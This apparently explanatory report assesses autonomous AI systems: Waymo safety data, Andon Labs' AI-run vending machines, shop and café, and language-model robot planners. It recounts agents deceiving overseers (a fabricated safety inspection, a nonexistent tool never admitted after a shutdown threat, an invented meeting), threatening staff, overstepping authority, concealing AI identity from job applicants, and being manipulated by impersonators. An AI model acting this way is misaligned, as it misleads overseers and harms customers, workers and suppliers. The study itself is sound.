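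Streetsblog USA (2026) objects that the human standard is "way too low". Teoh and colleagues note that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car can beat it and still drive less safely than a sober, attentive person could. They write that a lower crash rate alone does not make a driverless car "safe". Waymo has a partial answer from insurance claims over 25 million miles. Its cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment. The second comparison accounts for newer cars but still includes many distracted drivers.

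Waymo's cars have driven too few miles to compare deaths with those involving human drivers. At the rate Teoh and colleagues found, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, so even half that number could be due to chance. The results also don't apply to other companies. Most of them don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

Even allowing for these objections, Waymo's cars keep most of their safety advantage in everyday driving on city streets. A law that put an average human driver back in control of every Waymo car would probably cause hundreds more injury crashes over the same distance. Requiring a safety driver who only watches would do less harm, but the experiments on vigilance suggest that such drivers would watch poorly.

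### Rare failures across a whole fleet

An average crash rate is good evidence about mistakes that happen independently, such as one car misjudging one junction, because those mistakes have had many chances to appear over 271 million miles. It is much weaker evidence about faults that affect every car at once.

Part of the reason is that the crash rate counts only collisions. It doesn't include taxis that blocked streets during the blackout, or cars that drove past school buses' stop arms while children were boarding, unless they hit something. It also doesn't include delays to emergency services, such as an ambulance arriving ten minutes late because of stopped taxis.

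The rate also combines many versions of the software. The August 2025 release introduced the school-bus fault into more than 3,000 cars within weeks, while Waymo's overall crash figures remained excellent. The company accepts that a combined rate doesn't show whether the newest release is safe, and it relies on testing before release to establish that.

The hardest problem is that a fault shared by the whole fleet has had few chances to appear. San Francisco's fleet drove tens of millions of miles before December 2025, but those miles included very few large blackouts, and more driving on ordinary days would not have exposed the weakness. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. If disastrous fleet-wide failures happened at random at a steady rate, six years without one would still be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with one every two years. The fleet was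 tiny for much of that time, so the evidence is even weaker than this calculation suggests.

Such a failure could change the record even if it involved few cars. Waymo's advantage so far is 55 fewer serious crashes, so a faulty update or successful cyberattack would cancel it in a day if it caused a serious crash in one of every 80 cars in today's fleet. The average does not suggest that this is likely, but it does not rule it out.

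A company can also correct a fault across its whole fleet, which no one can do with human drivers. Waymo released the school-bus update in stages over 12 days, so a mistake in the update would have reached only some of the cars at first. The original fault still lasted more than six weeks after the first known incident. For a more dangerous fault, the company would need to be able to halt the fleet within minutes without leaving thousands of cars in traffic lanes, as happened with a few cars in San Francisco.

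Better reporting would show some of these faults earlier. Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its mileage by month and place, so that researchers can calculate crash rates quickly. Illegal passings of school buses should be counted separately. Waymo says its cars safely encounter thousands of school buses each week (Education Week, 2026). If NHTSA published the number of illegal passings, anyone could work out how often the cars fail to stop and compare that rate with human drivers' on the same routes.

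## A vending business, a shop and a café run by language models

Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, gives language models small businesses to run. This job is much broader than driving, which Waymo's engineers have spent years preparing their software to do, and nobody trained these models as managers. The models choose the stock, set the prices, deal with suppliers and, in the two most recent trials, hire people. Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded the company in late 2023 to build "the safe autonomous organization", according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*.

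### Project Vend

The first trial was Project Vend, which Andon Labs ran in 2025 with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The shop, in Anthropic's San Francisco office, consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Its emails went only to Andon Labs, whose staff stocked the shelves and posed as the wholesaler.

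Anthropic credits Claudius with quickly finding suppliers of unusual goods and starting a pre-order service after a customer suggested one. Claudius also refused requests for instructions on making harmful substances. But it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold cola for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same cola was free. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

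Claudius lost the most money on metal cubes. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others followed. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, then bought a large batch and sold them at a loss. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount, although they made up about 99 per cent of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

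On 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It then recorded in its notes an invented meeting at which security had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, and went back to selling snacks. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode. People noticed at once because the claims were absurd, but a false belief about a delivery date would have been much harder to spot.

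### An AI manager and a checklist

For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. It also gave Claudius a web browser, customer records, an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. The business grew to include machines in New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks had largely stopped by the end.

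Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and the number of free items fell by half. But when Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, Cash approved about eight times as often as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each cost the shop the full price of the item. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concludes that the business may have become profitable in spite of Cash.

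Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, so its second opinion was worth little. The cooling controller that Luo and colleagues tested had a similar limitation, since its ten neural networks could not expose a mistake they had all learned.

Required procedures worked better than the manager. Before quoting a price or delivery time for a new product, Claudius now had to check both with its research tools. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates grew longer, but they became realistic. Anthropic ranks this among the most effective changes, though it made several at once and its employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts. The requirement plausibly helped, because it made Claudius look up outside facts, whereas the manager only added another judgement.

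### Onions, a security guard and an election

The improved agents still made some strange agreements. An engineer asked Claudius to fix a price in advance for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents each. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the shop would pay the difference if the market price had risen or collect it if the price had fallen. This amounted to a bet on the price of onions, which the Onion Futures Act of 1958 forbids in the United States. A doubling of the price would have cost the shop only $260. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the law.

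On another occasion, an employee reported seeing people take items without paying. Claudius asked the employee to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone, and it backed down when a colleague mentioned both problems.

Claudius also mishandled a vote on what to call the new chief executive. An employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for it. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius accepted the votes and announced that Mihir himself was now chief executive. The people running the project had to put Cash back in charge.

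In the onion and security cases, a colleague who happened to be in the conversation caught the mistake. Anthropic's office was full of people who understood language models and enjoyed testing this one. An ordinary shop doesn't have such people around, so it would need to assign someone to catch mistakes.

### The purchase that a person still had to make

Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so a human was involved in every purchase. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives the best evidence of how much that check helped. By then the company had seven vending machines, run by six language models, in the offices of AI and related companies. The machines had taken in more than $14,000 from over 500 users, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff.

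In one case, someone created a Slack profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's. The agent could see only names, and the impostor persuaded it to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person had to make the final purchase.

In another, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 announced a "happy hour" in which everything cost a dollar and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck. It sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. By the agent's count, it had promised goods costing about $493,000 for $40 of revenue. After a customer asked whether this was sustainable, the agent requested guidance from Andon Labs and cancelled the orders.

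A reviewer needed little skill or time to reject a $5 laptop. Human approval is worthwhile when, as here, orders are few, errors are glaring and a mistake could cost far more than the shop would ever earn. Yet Andon Labs advertises itself with the slogan "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage". The slogan appears in *Andon Labs*, a profile by Y Combinator, one of the company's investors. In its safety report, however, the company said it planned to keep a person in the loop for high-stakes actions until it was certain that its models and controls could withstand such tricks.

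Agents also had trouble waiting for people. Andon Labs' staff paid refunds by hand, and when they didn't respond for about half an hour, one agent wrote page after page about a "nuclear payment" catastrophe and created many pointless notes and tasks. Andon Labs found that agents in this state could stop using their tools efficiently. An agent that depends on human approval therefore needs a way to handle delays without escalating like this.

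Staff could read most customer conversations but not everything the agents wrote, so Andon Labs used other language models to look for misconduct. These monitors were given only short stretches of text and often could not tell whether a statement was true. This matters most when an agent reports on the condition of a machine. Petersson asked one agent, running on a small OpenAI model, for the latest monthly safety inspection report on its vending machine. No such report existed, but the agent supplied a false link and a summary saying that the wiring met all requirements and there were no fire hazards. A monitor that read only the conversation would have found nothing odd.

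### The Wall Street Journal test

Anthropic's employees eventually lost interest in tricking Claudius, so the company let Wall Street Journal reporters test both versions of the system in their newsroom. The agent again had to order stock, set prices and make a profit. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the journalists quickly manipulated it. They got it to give away its entire inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), and the business went bankrupt.

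Human approval of purchases limited what the business spent on new stock, but it could not stop the agent from giving away goods already in the machine by setting their price to zero. A minimum price in the checkout software would have prevented this without anyone having to monitor the agent.

### Andon Market in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a full-sized shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. The company signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, as Stan reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). It told Luna to open a store and make a profit. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and uses security cameras, email and a phone line. It designed the brand, set the opening hours and stocked books, candles, prints and games.

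Luna managed the building work competently. It found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them when they had finished and posted a review, according to a company blog post quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. It also found a contractor to make the furniture and put up shelves. Thirteen days after the shop opened, *On Running a Real Business*, a page on its website written in Luna's voice, listed agreements to sell local artists' work, a new book club and growing revenue. An agent's account of its own success is weak evidence, although anyone could check whether the book club existed.

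Andon Labs' staff still approve Luna's significant purchases, according to a Moneywise article that also quotes Petersson telling USA Today that Luna had "full autonomy" apart from the lease. Andon Labs also employs the shop's workers itself, with guaranteed wages and full legal protection. Petersson described the business as having zero human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026), which is an exaggeration if people can refuse its larger payments.

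The agent, Luna, chose the staff. It advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and turned down people with computer science backgrounds who had never worked in a shop, which was sensible for a retail job. The founders told Good Morning America that they had expected such applicants to do well but did not intervene.

Andon Labs acknowledges on its website that Luna disclosed that it was an AI "when directly asked, but didn't always lead with it". One employee told Sources that Luna had revealed this only towards the end of a phone interview, which she found jarring. The founders replied that the practice was experimental and not a model for other businesses. But applicants can't decide whether to take part in an experiment if they don't know that the interviewer is a machine, and Luna could have told them in one sentence at the start of each call.

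Luna also made mistakes in routine administration. According to two second-hand accounts, it left the shop without proper staffing at the start, though Anochie says this happened on opening day and Blockchain News says it was the day after. While looking for a painter on the odd-jobs site Taskrabbit, it chose Afghanistan from a drop-down menu. Within weeks of the opening, Bloomberg ran a story headlined *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

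### The dismissal of August 2026

Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Over several months Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but it took no action under the employment contract. Andon Labs' staff eventually stepped in and asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules, then to consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and the staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

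People noticed the problem, raised the question, approved the answer and acted on it, although headlines described an AI that had fired a human. Luna contributed the policy and the recommendation. The company's review was less independent than it sounds, because the company had prompted the decision it was reviewing. Even so, the worker had received plenty of warnings, and the legal employer took the final step.

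Petersson observed that "a human boss would probably fire them much sooner", and said the trial had not shown an AI manager to be more ruthless. That is fair for this case, but Luna was lenient partly because it had forgotten a rule, and forgetting can just as easily hurt a worker. If Luna had agreed to let someone start late on Tuesdays and then forgotten the agreement, it might have issued warnings to someone who had done nothing wrong.

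The shop had made no profit by August. A San Francisco news site visited in September and, according to Slashdot's summary, found a store with no customers that was losing money fast.

### Andon Café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened its café in Stockholm on 18 April 2026. It signed the lease and gave an agent called Mona a budget of just over $21,000. Mona runs on Google's Gemini, and Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager* identifies the version as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human baristas make and serve the coffee, and Mona sends them instructions on Slack. An Andon Labs employee who lives nearby helps with the till and technical matters but rarely comes in, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026).

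The agent did much of the work of setting up the café well. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that it arranged electricity and internet access, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told Euronews (2026) that it also advertised for baristas, interviewed them by phone and hired them.

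Running the café day to day went worse. In the first week of stocktaking, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the sandwiches. It also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf in view of customers. These details come from Andon Labs' own account, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

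The café's early finances were poor but not hopeless. By May it had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left, though The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* reported 50 to 80 customers a day. If those figures are right, sales averaged about $400 a day, or $5 to $8 per customer.

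By November the curiosity had faded. On most days the café recorded fewer than ten purchases, Tuutti writes in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026). At the spring's average spend per purchase, ten purchases would bring in at most $80, probably less than one barista's wages for the day. On many days the café also spent at least as much on tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for) as it earned.

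### Why the agents failed

Lost memory explains many of the mistakes. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and an agent that works for months produces far more text than fits in it. Hanna Petersson blamed this limit for Mona's repeated orders. Once an old order dropped out of the window, the agent no longer had it in view. The same limit may explain why the café had too much bread on some days and none on others.

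Luna, by contrast, still had the attendance policy in its stored notes and found it as soon as someone told it to look. It needed a trigger to check its notes at the right moment rather than more storage. For example, a rule could have required it to open the attendance policy whenever a worker clocked in late. Ordinary stock-control software applies a similar check to supplies, blocking a second order of gloves while 2,900 are still on the shelf.

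The egg order had a different cause, which was that Mona had no view of the kitchen and was guessing from what cafés usually contain. An egg order looks reasonable in text, and tinned tomatoes do solve the problem of fresh ones going off. Google's cooling controller received readings from thousands of sensors, but Mona depended on baristas who often learned of an order only when it arrived. A list of the kitchen's equipment would have prevented the egg order, but it would not have covered everything. Luo and colleagues found a similar limit when building managers tried to write down all that could go wrong in a cooling plant.

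The models' eagerness to please did the most damage to Project Vend. Anthropic suspects that they made decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice" because they were trained as helpful assistants. The controller in the fish warehouse had a similar fault, as it excelled at a measurable goal that was not quite what the owners wanted. During the happy hour, a customer gave the agent a new goal. The agent had agreed to include scores for trust and business in every message, and Andon Labs thought that it focused more on those scores than on profit. Reminding it of the profit target helped.

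A model's tendency to please whoever is asking can also mislead its supervisors. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 falsely told Andon Labs that it had a tool for filling an Amazon shopping cart, and when staff doubted this, it gave them a name and a list of inputs for the tool. After Backlund threatened to replace the model or shut the system down, the agent promised to stop using the tool but never admitted that it did not exist. Sterz and colleagues require an overseer to know enough about what a system is doing, and an overseer who relies on the system's own answers may not.

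The legal mistakes bear on the argument against full control that a system's training does not cover all human rules. In the onion case, the agent failed to apply a rule that its training probably covered. The onion law is a popular piece of American trivia that almost certainly appears in the text Claude learned from, and Seymour Cash accepted the point as soon as an employee raised it. A required legal check before every unusual contract is likely to help more with such failures than further training on statutes.

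Workplace customs are harder to check because fewer of them are written down. PC Gamer reports that Mona often messaged the baristas outside their working hours, which Swedish employees in particular tend to resent. The OECD's database of AI incidents also has an AI-written entry on the café, *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), but the entry is inconsistent. Its summary lists concerns about labour rights and employees' well-being but no direct harm so far, while according to its explanation, the AI's management of staff has already led to violations of labour rights.

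### Would a better model or a human have done better?

All of these agents ran on models that their developers have since surpassed. Project Vend began with Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025, and even Luna's Sonnet 4.6 and Mona's Gemini 3.1 Pro are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models can work on one task for much longer without losing track of what they are doing, so failures of memory and planning should become rarer. Project Vend improved within months because of newer models and better tools.

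Simulations give some indication of this progress. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes an Andon Labs benchmark of the same name, in which an agent runs an imaginary vending business for a year and faces dishonest suppliers and other disruptions. The agent's score is its average over five attempts. Some models have also misbehaved deliberately in the simulated business. A high score is good evidence that an agent can keep track of its affairs, but weaker evidence that it can manage physical things such as eggs and stoves, because everything in a simulation reaches the agent as text and the designers have already decided what matters.

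The losses are also weaker evidence about AI management than the headlines suggested, because nobody has run Andon Market or the café under a human manager for comparison. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, alternated their cooling controller with a conventional one in the same buildings. Many new shops and cafés fail with people in charge. Andon Market sells candles, board games and its own branded merchandise in an expensive district, and it might have lost money under a human manager too.

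The agents are partly to blame for the business idea, since Luna chose the candles. But Andon Labs chose the premises and the types of business, a shop and a café. Andon Labs also attracted visitors who came to see an AI at work and had little reason to return. After 13 days, Luna's web page already included a line about this risk: "The novelty brings people in once." A human manager might also have gone bankrupt in Stockholm. The specific mistakes are better evidence of the agents' limitations than the financial accounts, because a human manager would have known, for example, whether the kitchen had a stove.

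### People who never agreed to take part

The employees who bought tungsten cubes from Claudius knew it was a language model and enjoyed the game, and the reporters in New York had agreed to test it. The later trials involved people who had not chosen to take part. To get the outdoor seating permit, Mona sent the Swedish police a sketch it had generated without having seen the street, and the police returned it for revision. When Mona made a mistake with an order, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order.

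Willison considers this unethical. He enjoys the anecdotes but objects to experiments that "steal time from people". He compares them with an earlier trial, AI Village, whose agents sent the programmer Rob Pike an unwanted thank-you email. He thinks the operators should keep a person in the loop for any outgoing action that affects others.

Andon Labs defends these projects on the grounds that AI-run businesses are coming anyway. Hanna Petersson told Euronews that the company wanted to find out which ethical questions arise before AI employers become a reality. This argument has some merit. The designer of a simulation would probably not have thought to include a police officer puzzled by an imaginary street plan, and a public failure in a café is a low-stakes warning to anyone planning to give an agent control of something more dangerous.

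Andon Labs saves staff time by not reviewing messages, but other people have to deal with the errors. Suppose that one email in five contains a mistake that wastes 20 minutes of a supplier's time, an average of four minutes per email. If an Andon Labs employee could check each email in a minute and catch half of the mistakes, each minute of checking would save suppliers two minutes on average. Review would be worthwhile overall, but not for Andon Labs, which would gain little from the time suppliers saved.

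Responsibility raises a similar problem. TBS Graduates' *AI manages Swedish café while humans still brew the coffee* includes a critic's comparison with opening Pandora's box, and raises the question of who is answerable when an AI manager makes a mistake. At Andon Market the answer is fairly clear, but only because Andon Labs, not the AI, holds the lease and employs the staff.

Andon Labs knows from experience that it can review its agents' messages before they are sent and still learn from them. In 2025, a customer who pretended to have a million dollars asked one of its vending agents to obtain new language-processing algorithms. The agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposing to license some. A human reviewer stopped the email before it was sent, and Andon Labs included the draft in its safety report as an example of poor judgement.

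## Robots controlled by general-purpose models

When the agent Mona ordered eggs for a café with no stove, the baristas could put them on a shelf. That protection is missing when a model controls a robot, because its decisions become movements with no person in between.

### From an instruction to a movement

Many humanoid robots use two AI models, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains. A planner, usually a language model that also processes images, works out the steps of a task. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns each step into low-level commands. For example, when someone tells a kitchen robot to clear the table, the planner uses the instruction and pictures from the robot's cameras to pick a step, such as carrying the pot to the sink. The VLA sets the joint angles and the grip, and motor software moves the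 arm. The planner then checks new pictures to see if the step worked.

The planner gets most of its knowledge from text and images, whereas a VLA depends heavily on demonstrations. The designer of a set of household tests explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that somebody steers the robot through a task by remote control hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings.

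Errors can enter at every stage. 新智元's Chinese report *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated robot test in which noisy images and obstructed lenses lowered the scores of all four language models. In another trial, a model correctly identified a pot but gripped it awkwardly, and lifted it properly only after the researchers added a hint about where to hold it.

The robot also has to detect its own mistakes. When the researchers withheld feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90 to 80 per cent, and the average run took almost 80 per cent longer. When they removed the record of earlier actions, the system put a block in its box in only two of four layouts, compared with all four when it had the record. In both failures, it was holding the block and kept repeating the same attempt to place it.

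Later stages seldom correct an earlier error. If the planner mistakes bleach for vinegar, a VLA that works well will still pour the bleach. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a robot safety laboratory, point out that a fault in one layer can cause unintended behaviour in all the layers after it.

Language models are also slow. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, attributes this to their thinking time and the speed of the internet connection. A planner that takes four seconds per decision cannot catch a slipping glass, so faster software on the robot has to do it. Plans can also go out of date during the delay. A kitchen may be empty when the planner decides to carry a hot pan across it, but a child may have walked in four seconds later.

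What a language model can do with a robot depends on the software between them. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control the robot's joints directly, but completed real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained.

### Butter-Bench

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from Andon Labs, tested language models as the planner for a robot. The models controlled a small wheeled robot with a camera and no arms, so poor object handling could not affect the results. To deliver butter in an office, the robot had to find the packages by the door, work out which one held the butter, and take the butter to a colleague.

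The researchers divided the job into five tasks, added a sixth that combined them, and tested each model five times on every task. Three people did the same tasks by remote control, with the same tools and no advance knowledge of the building. They averaged 95 per cent, while the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40 per cent.

The models were particularly bad at tasks that involved other people. In one task, the colleague had left the spot marked on the map, and the robot had to notice this and ask where to go. The human operators always succeeded, but no model ever did. In another, the robot had to wait until the colleague confirmed taking the butter. The operators succeeded in two-thirds of their attempts, and no model succeeded in more than one-fifth. One model, Grok 4, announced its delivery and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later.

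A model also steered the robot down the stairs before the researchers had explained that it had wheels. Another time, a model tried to photograph some stairs to warn people about them, and drove the robot off the edge because it could not control small movements. Sharrock and colleagues added to the instructions that the robot has wheels, but they doubt that anyone could list every such constraint for a more complex machine.

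Five runs per task is a small sample, and the scoring was sometimes harsh. Claude Opus 4.1 tentatively identified the right bag, got lost while trying to take a closer look, and received no credit for its caution. All the models are also more than a year old.

### Three trials in November 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested much stronger models on a robot that is harder to control, a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model practised five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 came next with 43.

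GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 40 episodes of four tasks: playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal. It succeeded in only 21 of the other 60 episodes, or 35 per cent. All the models together put five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

Success rates on real robots are improving quickly too. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports a test by the robotics company XDOF in which models controlled two-armed robots in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2 per cent, up from 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks general language models first and second at robot control, ahead of every model built for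 robots, although most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

The highest success rate is 96 per cent, which 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports for a robot sorting parts in Mercedes-Benz factories. The robot was controlled by Gemini Robotics 2.5, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action (VLA) model. DeepMind tested it on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in sorted containers. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, while a second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the work. According to the 凤凰网科技 article, DeepMind has not disclosed the number of attempts, their duration or the speed of the line.

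A success rate measured over few attempts is imprecise. If the robot succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 86 to 99.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

On 2 and 3 November, the manufacturer Agibot had six of its humanoids staff a less orderly workplace, a convenience store in Shanghai, for 24 hours and livestreamed the shift. They completed 1,730 tasks, according to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026), including 369 retrievals and deliveries of goods and 147 coffees. People tested them by putting obstacles in their way and shaking a container while a robot tried to pick up food. The robots worked at a modest rate of one task each every five minutes, and two in five of the tasks were greetings.

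Four of the robots passed the final assessment. The one that patrolled the shelves failed because it restocked them too slowly. The cleaning robot found a full bin during the night, left its route and ran out of the shop. A safety envelope ending at the door would have kept it inside, even if its software could not handle a full bin. TechSpot notes that it is unclear from the reports whether people helped the robots or took them away to charge. The trial is therefore weak evidence that humanoids could run a shop alone.

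### Why a factory cell is easier than a home

Engineers at Mercedes knew the brackets, the bins and the order of work in advance, and could prepare the model for them. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of extra training had improved the model considerably and that its performance dropped only slightly on the real line, according to *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026). A home robot has to cope with its owner's crockery, pets and habits without such preparation, so it faces distribution shift from its first use.

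The previous version of DeepMind's model had very different success rates on jobs that look alike. On one robot, it unscrewed light bulbs 92 per cent of the time but screwed them in just 36 per cent of the time, according to DeepMind figures in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. It succeeded with a dustpan in 32 per cent of attempts. DeepMind reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 improves on earlier success rates by 30 to 100 per cent, depending on the task. Even if the dustpan rate doubled, the robot would still fail in more than one of every three attempts.

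A success rate that suits a factory may also be too low for a home. A robot that does 50 chores a day and succeeds at 96 per cent of them fails twice a day on average. On a production line, a worker can spot a missing bracket before anyone drives the car. At home, the robot might spill a pan of hot oil when the only person in the kitchen is a four-year-old child.

Some skills carry over to new robots and settings. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that tasks it had taught to only one type of robot also worked on Apollo and on a two-armed machine. Alt and colleagues cite a model, π0.5, that works in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms, but also tests in which robot models do worse with unfamiliar objects and surroundings. The designer who spoke to Scientific American admits to having "wildly underestimated" what robots with cameras and simple grippers could do. Such robots may well be able to handle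 laundry before long.

### Correct movements and a wrong act

Making a robot more dexterous does not improve its judgement about what it should do. Alt and colleagues give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. Suppose the child points at the knife block and asks for one. The robot identifies the right object, takes it out without dropping it, moves slowly, touches nobody and offers the handle first. All of these movements would be correct if an adult making dinner had asked. The robot's mistake is deciding to give a toddler a knife, and greater dexterity would only help it carry out that decision more reliably.

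*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robev and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a robot puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table. The paper attributes such accidents partly to a lack of semantic understanding, meaning that the robot understands the instruction and identifies the objects correctly but misses what the situation implies. In these cases the robot misses something that is common knowledge, whereas only the villagers knew about the flood road. A better model is therefore more likely to help with the knife than with the locked gates.

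An instruction can also be wrong because of whom it harms. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025) asked language models how a robot should treat different people and whether it should carry out various instructions. The answers marked people described as "gypsy" or "mute" as untrustworthy, but not people described as "European" or "able-bodied". Models also accepted violent or unlawful instructions, such as taking away a person's mobility aid. Removing a wheelchair could leave its owner stranded even if the robot moved gently and hit nothing.

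The models, which were far weaker than those of late 2026, gave these answers in text, and no robot acted on them. The study is good evidence that a model can be fluent enough to plan for a robot and still lack the judgement to refuse, but it does not show how often a current robot would obey.

DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether a model recognises physical danger. Sermanet and colleagues (2025) built it partly from hospital reports of ordinary injuries, and asked models to judge whether an action was undesirable. Models did better when given written rules for robots, and with the best set of rules their answers matched human judgements 84.3 per cent of the time. In November 2026 DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which contains several hundred harmful requests worded as normal ones. DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5 per cent of them, up from 82 per cent for the earlier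 Gemini Robotics ER 2.

That is a large improvement, but 凤凰网科技 points out that the score is for Argon, not Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moved the arms at Mercedes. Argon's ability to spot a dangerous request protects the toddler only if Argon, or a model as good, checks the request before the arm moves and can stop the arm.

### Force limits, cages and checks on meaning

Engineers have several established ways to make robots safe, and the knife shows what each can do.

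| Safeguard | What it prevents | The knife and the toddler |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on force and speed | Injuries from the robot's own impact | No help, because the robot moves gently |
| A cage or fence | Contact between robots and people | Effective, but a caged robot is little use in a home |
| A stop button | Whatever a person notices in time | Effective if an adult is watching and within reach |
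| A check on meaning | Actions that a model recognises as dangerous | Effective if the model identifies the child and the risk |

Only the check on meaning addresses the decision itself, and it is the hardest of the four to certify. An engineer can measure whether a force limit holds, but a model's judgement can be right a thousand times and still fail on an unusual scene. The checker may also share the planner's weaknesses, as the AI chief executive Seymour Cash shared those of the shop agent it supervised. Alt and colleagues cite a test called IS-Bench, in which making a model reason about safety at each step reduced danger but left it much less able to finish tasks.

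Stopping a robot is not always safe. A two-legged robot needs power to keep its balance, so cutting the power can make it fall on the person who pressed the stop button. A robot holding a hot pan needs to put the pan down before it stops.

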